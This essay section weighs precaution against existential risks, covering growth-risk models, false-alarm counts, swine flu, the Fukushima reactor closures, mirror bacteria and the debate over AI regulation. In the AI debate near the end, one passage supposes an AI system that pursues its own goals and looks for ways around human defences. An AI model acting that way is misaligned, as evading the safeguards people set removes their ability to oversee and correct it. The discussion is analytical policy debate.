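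Boyd and Wilson suggest that governments could prepare for a few harmful conditions, such as blocked sunlight or the loss of electricity, whatever causes them. Like the granary described earlier, an alternative food supply would help whether an asteroid, a volcano or a nuclear war had darkened the sky.

Liu and colleagues concede that reducing vulnerability would make little or no difference against some hazards, such as a physics experiment that altered this region of space and made life impossible. They treat AI differently because it could also contribute to disaster through unemployment, cyberattacks or political distrust.

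Resilience more clearly helps against these lesser harms. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries able to absorb frequent AI accidents will keep more of the technology's benefits. He is writing about the many possible futures between extreme abundance and extinction, so his argument doesn't settle whether resilience would help against an AI trying to kill everyone.

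### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Economic growth pays for most kinds of general capacity. Aschenbrenner argued in *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turned this claim into a series of models in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

In the simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops at a level with some risk will eventually suffer a catastrophe, because it faces that risk every year. If the danger fades quickly enough as technology advances, faster progress makes survival more likely by reducing the years spent at each dangerous level. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Faster progress therefore never makes survival less likely in this model, though it may raise the risk for a time.

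The fuller model explains why the danger might fade. People can consume a share *x* of what their technology, at level *A*, makes possible, and they sacrifice the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^α × *x*^β

In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, *x* falls to a half and the risk is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves. A poor society values extra consumption too much to forgo it, so its risk rises as technology improves. As the society grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

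Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's risk at about 0.1% a year and let technology improve by 2% a year. In their model, the risk rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, as much as making the next ten years perfectly safe. Consumption eventually grows by only 0.8% a year, because people give up an ever larger share of what they could consume for the sake of safety. The model therefore does not support faster growth with little regulation, since growth reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

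The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Extra consumption must lose its value quickly.** The utility function −1/*c* used earlier satisfies this condition. If the value falls too slowly, people never sacrifice enough for safety, catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can bring it sooner.
- **Safety measures must be able to outpace danger.** Aschenbrenner's original *Existential Risk and Growth* warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if larger economies create much more risk and research quickly becomes less productive.
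- **Protective and dangerous technologies must speed up together.** In one example, safety tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of survival can fall to zero.
- **The danger must come from having technologies, not from inventing them.** As in the earlier example of risky experiments, speed makes no difference if each invention is a gamble with fixed odds and policy stays the same. If haste worsens the odds enough, faster progress increases the total risk. Stopping altogether is then the safest course.
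- **Governments must respond reasonably well.** A severe and lasting failure of policy could reverse the result.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI. A country can develop AI faster without developing the institutions that control it any faster, and much of the feared danger comes from developing more capable systems. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that rich countries, however much they consume, may spend on dangerous technology because they fear defeat by a rival. The model has a single planner, so it omits this rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy may be far from optimal, citing Shulman and Thornley.

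*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a less hopeful case, in which AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. Faster growth then raises the yearly chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, a planner will tolerate very little of this risk, no matter how much growth AI offers. The same rapid decline in the value of extra consumption makes growth safe in the more hopeful model.

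In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety. Like Deutsch's case for innovation, this is an argument against general stagnation, but it does not rule out slowing a single technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes more cautiously from earlier models of this kind that safety may deserve more weight than faster growth, all else being equal.

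### Do governments pay for resilience?

The Kuznets curve requires richer societies to spend more on safety, but American spending on public health preparedness has followed recent fears more closely than income. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters, Congress greatly increased federal support for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. According to the non-profit Trust for America's Health, the main grant then fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, even before adjusting for inflation, while Americans grew richer. This decline is what one would expect if spending depends on a threat people remember, although eighteen years is short for a model that covers centuries, and one grant is a small part of a country's safety spending.

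Voters give politicians little reason to spend on preparedness. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

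Even plans for general resilience tend to reflect familiar threats. Boyd and Wilson observe that New Zealand's 2019 National Disaster Resilience Strategy focuses heavily on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis and never mentions global catastrophic risks. They blame short election cycles and the division of government into departments that each look after their own risks. They propose a permanent body, independent of party politics, to examine extreme risks together. Such a body could keep attention on these risks between disasters, but a government would still have to fund its recommendations.

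Jackson hopes that self-interest will help, because companies and countries that limit the damage from AI accidents may overtake competitors that adopted AI first. This could lead them to fund protection against frequent accidents, whose damage they can see. They have less incentive to prepare for a disaster that may never happen and would ruin their competitors as well.

Finland is the most encouraging example. It kept emergency stocks of grain, fuel and medical supplies long after the Cold War, and in March 2020 it could send masks from its reserves to hospitals while other countries struggled to buy them. But Finland built these stocks in case of war, and it shares a long border with Russia. A government that wants general capacity may have to justify it by a threat that voters already fear, and choose supplies and skills that would also help against other threats.

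## What has precaution cost, and how often have warnings been right?

Voters sometimes fear threats that are not real. A government that acts on a false alarm wastes money and may hurt people, but ignoring a true warning lets the harm happen. Both sides in the dispute over precaution cite past cases. For example, in 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison the public. Companies kept selling leaded petrol for cars until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop.

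### Counting the two errors

Lead in petrol is one of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes on how governments respond to signs of danger. All 14 case studies in the first volume, from 2001, covered hazards that someone had pointed out and governments had failed to prevent. Nine chapters of the second volume, on subjects such as mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and second-hand smoke, describe similar failures, in which there was enough evidence to act much earlier and the companies responsible were slow and sometimes obstructive.

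The European Environment Agency's editors selected these cases with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health, and gave them to experts who had already studied them. Cases chosen because a warning proved right can show how officials came to ignore it, but not what share of warnings prove right. The agency also takes a side in the dispute. A later chapter, *More or less precaution?*, blames opposition to the precautionary principle on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence.

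While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, and received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later searched for such examples themselves. They combed the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later science gave at least 67% confidence that it did not pose the suspected risk. Counting the entries in their published list gives these totals:

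| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a risk of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were an American decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a blight returned, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, and regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation.

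Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 cases cannot support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, because it is not a sample of all warnings or of all regulations. Most of the cases came from a few authors, several of them hostile to regulation, so the result mainly shows that these critics often chose poor examples. The share of false alarms also depends on the unsettled cases. Among the 32 cases where the review found either a real risk or a false alarm, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the unsettled alarms turned out to be false, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or more than half.

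The definition also leaves out much of what people mean by excessive precaution. The review would not count a rule that requires enormous spending on a real but tiny risk, though an economist would object to it. It also does not count alarms that did harm without any regulation, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine caused autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for classifying risks as real on weak grounds, sometimes treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such standards.

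Even a complete and accurate count of how often warnings were right would not show whether governments should heed fewer of them. *The False Alarm Conundrum* gives the example of a watch that checks its wearers for an irregular heartbeat. Its false alarm rate is only 1%, but 10 of its 12 alarms are false because so few wearers have the condition. Most alarms about rare dangers will be false for the same reason, even if the people who raise them are good at spotting danger. Whether to heed them depends on what a response costs and how much harm a missed warning would do.

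### The pandemic that never came

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every new strain the experts knew of had caused a major epidemic, and they expected this one to return the following winter. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for the whole population of about 200 million.

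The feared pandemic never arrived. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had received 107 reports, including six deaths. The disease occurred in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, the vaccinated group would have had 200 to 400 cases, rather than the fewer than 40 expected without the vaccine.

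According to Hansen and Tickner, the federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and states and localities about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses. The total, about $224 million, was small compared with the cost of the 1968 pandemic, which killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented all of a similar loss, Ford's $135 million was worth spending if the probability of a pandemic was at least about 3.5%. With the final bill, the threshold rises to about 6%, or somewhat more if one also counts the harm to the people who fell ill.

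A decision to act can therefore be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false. The stronger criticism of the programme is that officials did not change it in response to new evidence. In one British experiment, only four of six volunteers given the virus developed symptoms, all minor, and a study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. One member of the vaccine advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the full committee never properly discussed the idea. Some members thought that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long, and in 1957 the epidemic had indeed arrived before most of the vaccine was in use. Still, a smaller first round of vaccinations might have revealed the side effects before 40 million people had received the vaccine.

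### Closing reactors after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japan took its remaining reactors out of service over the next 14 months and restarted only a few in the following years. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Both countries were responding to a real danger, but economists have tried to work out whether the closures caused more deaths than they prevented.

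After the 2011 Fukushima accident, power companies in Japan replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised the price of electricity. In 2019 the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 large cities with 28% of the population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the total would be about 4,600. By comparison, a 2012 study by John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson projected about 130 eventual cancer deaths from the accident's radiation, with a range from 15 to 1,100. The evacuation killed more than a thousand people, many of them elderly patients, during the move or in its aftermath.

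In Germany, closing nuclear plants may have caused deaths through air pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. They put the cost to society at $12 billion a year, then revised it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. They still concluded that the closures could be justified only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

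These numbers depend on what would have happened otherwise. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated that Japan and Germany could have prevented 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. That alternative is much more demanding than keeping the reactors and changing nothing else. Defenders of the German policy reply that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, an effect that an estimate of how existing plants would have run cannot include. In Japan, the government had just discovered serious failures of safety regulation, so it had good reason to inspect the other reactors before restarting them, whether or not it was right to keep most of them closed for years.

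The accident could also have been worse. While it was still under way, the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which residents as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. Someone who gives such an outcome a substantial probability may think closing the reactors was justified despite the estimated deaths. But this case shows more clearly than the swine flu programme how precaution can do harm that hardly anyone notices. Patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome could sue the government that had vaccinated them, whereas no record linked deaths in cold homes to a closed reactor, and economists had to infer the connection from statistics.

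Hansen and Tickner do not count the halt in building American reactors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as a false alarm. They point out that the risk of accidents was real, nuclear waste was a further problem, and utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by the end of 1975 because of rising costs and weak demand. Those earlier deferrals are a good reason not to blame precaution for the whole decline of the American industry. But a country can overreact to a real danger, so Hansen and Tickner leave the economists' question unanswered.

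### Restraint before the capability exists

The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala, Jack Szostak and Craig Venter, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one, and published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why.

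Much of the immune system works by recognising the shape of an invader's molecules and cutting up its proteins, and many of these steps would probably fail against reversed molecules. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and other predators might get little nourishment from them. The bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. The scientists feared that a hardy strain might escape, spread through soil and water, and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with nothing to keep its numbers down. Most of the argument rests on theory and experiments with individual mirror molecules, because nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without making one.

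The group expected that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade. It called on scientists not to try, and on funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not serious. Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave up the goal. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where to set the limits. In 2026 a mirror bacterium was still most of a decade away by the group's estimate. No treaty specifically prohibited making one, so the restraint depended on scientists and their funders.

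Scientists disagree most about where to stop short of making a living mirror cell. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can already make small ones. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins, would make large ones much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Stopping before the ribosome would give a wider margin of safety but would mean giving up more potential medicines.

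This restraint requires people to give up about as little as precaution against an existential danger can. It forbids only the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody yet depends on. Chemists can pursue most of the benefits in other ways, and the people giving something up are mostly those who would have created the risk. The case also comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for basing a decision on the worst case. But it is poor evidence that such restraint is usually easy, because no company had a product to sell and no army is known to have wanted a mirror bacterium.

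If the restraint on mirror bacteria lasts, nobody will ever find out whether the warning was true. A future historian applying Hansen and Tickner's standards would have to list the case as unsettled. A count of confirmed disasters therefore leaves out true warnings that people heeded in time, though heeding a mistaken warning also keeps people from discovering that it was mistaken.

### When the response does the damage

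Precaution can also give governments powers that they later misuse. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call the chance that a remedy causes harm "response risk", and warn that fear of extinction could justify more extreme measures than any ordinary emergency. They describe a "Stomp Reflex" in which governments use a crisis to tighten control and escape scrutiny. The Patriot Act, which the United States passed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, became a legal basis for much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. During the Cold War, the threat of sudden nuclear attack led the United States to let the president order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. The threat also led to extensive military secrecy, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that this secrecy did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

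A study of natural disasters found that more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that such powers may make disasters deadlier, but countries that grant them may also have weaker institutions, which could cause both the powers and the deaths.

The fear of overpopulation is a clearer example. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines on that scale did not occur, partly because farmers adopted much more productive varieties of wheat and rice. Similar fears helped win foreign and domestic support for population control in India. After the government declared a state of emergency in 1975, officials sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many of them under threats or pressure. Forced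 sterilisation would have been a grave wrong even if the warning had been true.

A response that creates its own existential risk can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0.5%, but had a 0.7% chance of becoming a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Extinction and permanent tyranny are both existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so the system would raise the total risk from 1% to about 1.2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but anyone who recommends such a system has to judge both risks. An argument that deep uncertainty calls for caution about a dangerous technology applies equally to the surveillance.

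Cremer and Kemp think scholars of existential risk dismiss bans and moratoriums on dangerous technologies too quickly. They cite the 1970s treaty against using weather modification in war as evidence that countries can restrain themselves. Their main remedy is democratic control, in which citizens' assemblies and voters would judge which risks to take. They argue that ordinary people would bear the consequences and would be unlikely to accept enormous sacrifices based on speculative calculations.

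Democratic approval can make a restriction legitimate and keep it open to reversal, but it does not guarantee a good decision. The German parliament approved the nuclear phase-out in June 2011 by 513 votes to 79. If Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha are right, this popular precaution caused more deaths than it prevented. The two parts of the argument are also in some tension, because a ban on a technology that small groups could develop in secret might need some of the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear.

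Some people who favour restrictions acknowledge the problem of legitimacy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that government action on AI can coerce people who doubt the risks, and that "there is some chance they are right". He therefore wants rules that are simple and impose the smallest burden needed to achieve their goal. This standard seems fair, but it doesn't specify who decides what the goal should be.

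### Does AI justify extraordinary measures?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) sets out a case for treating AI differently from earlier technologies. He highly praises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology and agrees that it fits much of the evidence. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Even radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, were growing in number and earning more. But Thompson also asks what would follow if the essay were wrong.

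The opposing view, as Thompson presents it, is that AI will soon write the code for better AI, which will in turn write the code for still better AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 60%. Such a system could quickly develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets or viruses. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that this would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI cannot do.

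Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month. They quote Thompson's conclusion that AI's unforeseen abilities make it abnormal, and that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. They complain that he does not say what the regulations would be, and suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

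- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. These marks distinguish precautions that people often treat alike. The restraint on mirror bacteria anticipates harm, but it mainly restricts the researchers who would create the danger, and it bypasses nobody. Ford's vaccination programme also anticipated harm, but Congress voted the money and people could refuse the injection.

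Kapoor and Narayanan repeat their earlier argument that limits on access to AI would need increasingly harsh enforcement, and they compare these limits with nuclear weapons control. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has worked as well as it has because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the most advanced models are "at most a few months" ahead of those that anyone can get. A government determined to prevent misuse would therefore have to restrict the publication of models, then perhaps research, and then perhaps where researchers may work.

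Their other comparison is with encryption. In the 1990s the American government feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An early ban could have done a lot of harm for little benefit. But the history is reassuring about precaution, because the country could undo restrictions that had come to look mistaken. A powerful industry wanted the restrictions lifted, as AI companies would, and the policy's failure did not put anyone's survival at risk.

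A delay of a few months may help if people use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider this a fairly mild intervention. The disagreement is over how to use that time. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find the flaws in their software, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because these defences work wherever an attack comes from. If preparation takes two years and a restriction provides three months, the restriction helps little unless preparation has already begun.

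Governments have mostly not begun to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the government's record on it has been "underwhelming", and that Washington had not acted even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. They blame a political system that gives people too many chances to block a decision. Extraordinary measures are tempting because a president can order them alone and the burden falls on unpopular companies. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair the normal process of government, which is a reasonable long-run aim. But resilience cannot protect anyone until it is built, and someone who expects dangerous AI soon may prefer a crude restriction now to a better policy that Congress may never pass.

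Their argument is also mainly about people misusing AI. Software patches and DNA screening would help much less against a system that pursued its own goals and could look for ways around these defenses, which is closer to the threat Thompson describes. His case has a gap too. He notes that the first country to build self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, but a government that believed this would have a reason to race ahead as well as a reason to restrict AI.

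### Why the tally says little about extinction

The cases of saccharin, swine flu and leaded petrol concern harms that some people survived to count. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record will contain only failed ones, whether the danger was negligible or people were lucky. Past failures are therefore weak evidence about the next prediction, especially if it concerns a new technology.

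One missed warning could also outweigh all the false alarms. At the earlier figures of $3.4 quadrillion for the deaths of all Americans and $100 billion for a safety programme, one programme that prevented extinction would be worth as much as 34,000 programmes cost. A government could fund a thousand programmes against dangers that turned out to be imaginary and still claim that its policy was sound.

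This is also the argument's flaw, because if no number of false alarms can count against a policy, its supporters can excuse any waste or restriction, including those promoted by people who profit from alarm. The 34,000 programmes would cost about 110 years of American national income, so the country would run out of money long before it reached the number the argument allows. Counting future generations removes even that limit. Every false prophet could have used the same reasoning. Ehrlich, for example, could have said that famine on such a scale would be so terrible that India's sterilisations were worth the risk of his being wrong.

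A government can still judge warnings of extinction by the smaller claims that usually come with them, which others can check first. For example, immunologists can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, and if the cells destroyed them easily, much of the case against mirror bacteria would fail. People whose smaller predictions keep turning out wrong deserve less trust about the large one, even if it cannot be scored. This standard is harder to apply when the feared system does not yet exist and those warning about it predict little that could be observed before the catastrophe.

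We know more about the harm precautions cause than about how often warnings of extinction are right, because people survive a false alarm and can measure its effects. Giving up mirror bacteria closes off a few lines of research. Closing reactors may have killed thousands of people, and India's sterilization campaign violated millions. Even without knowing how often the warnings are right, a society could reasonably heed many more of them if the responses were as limited as giving up mirror bacteria.
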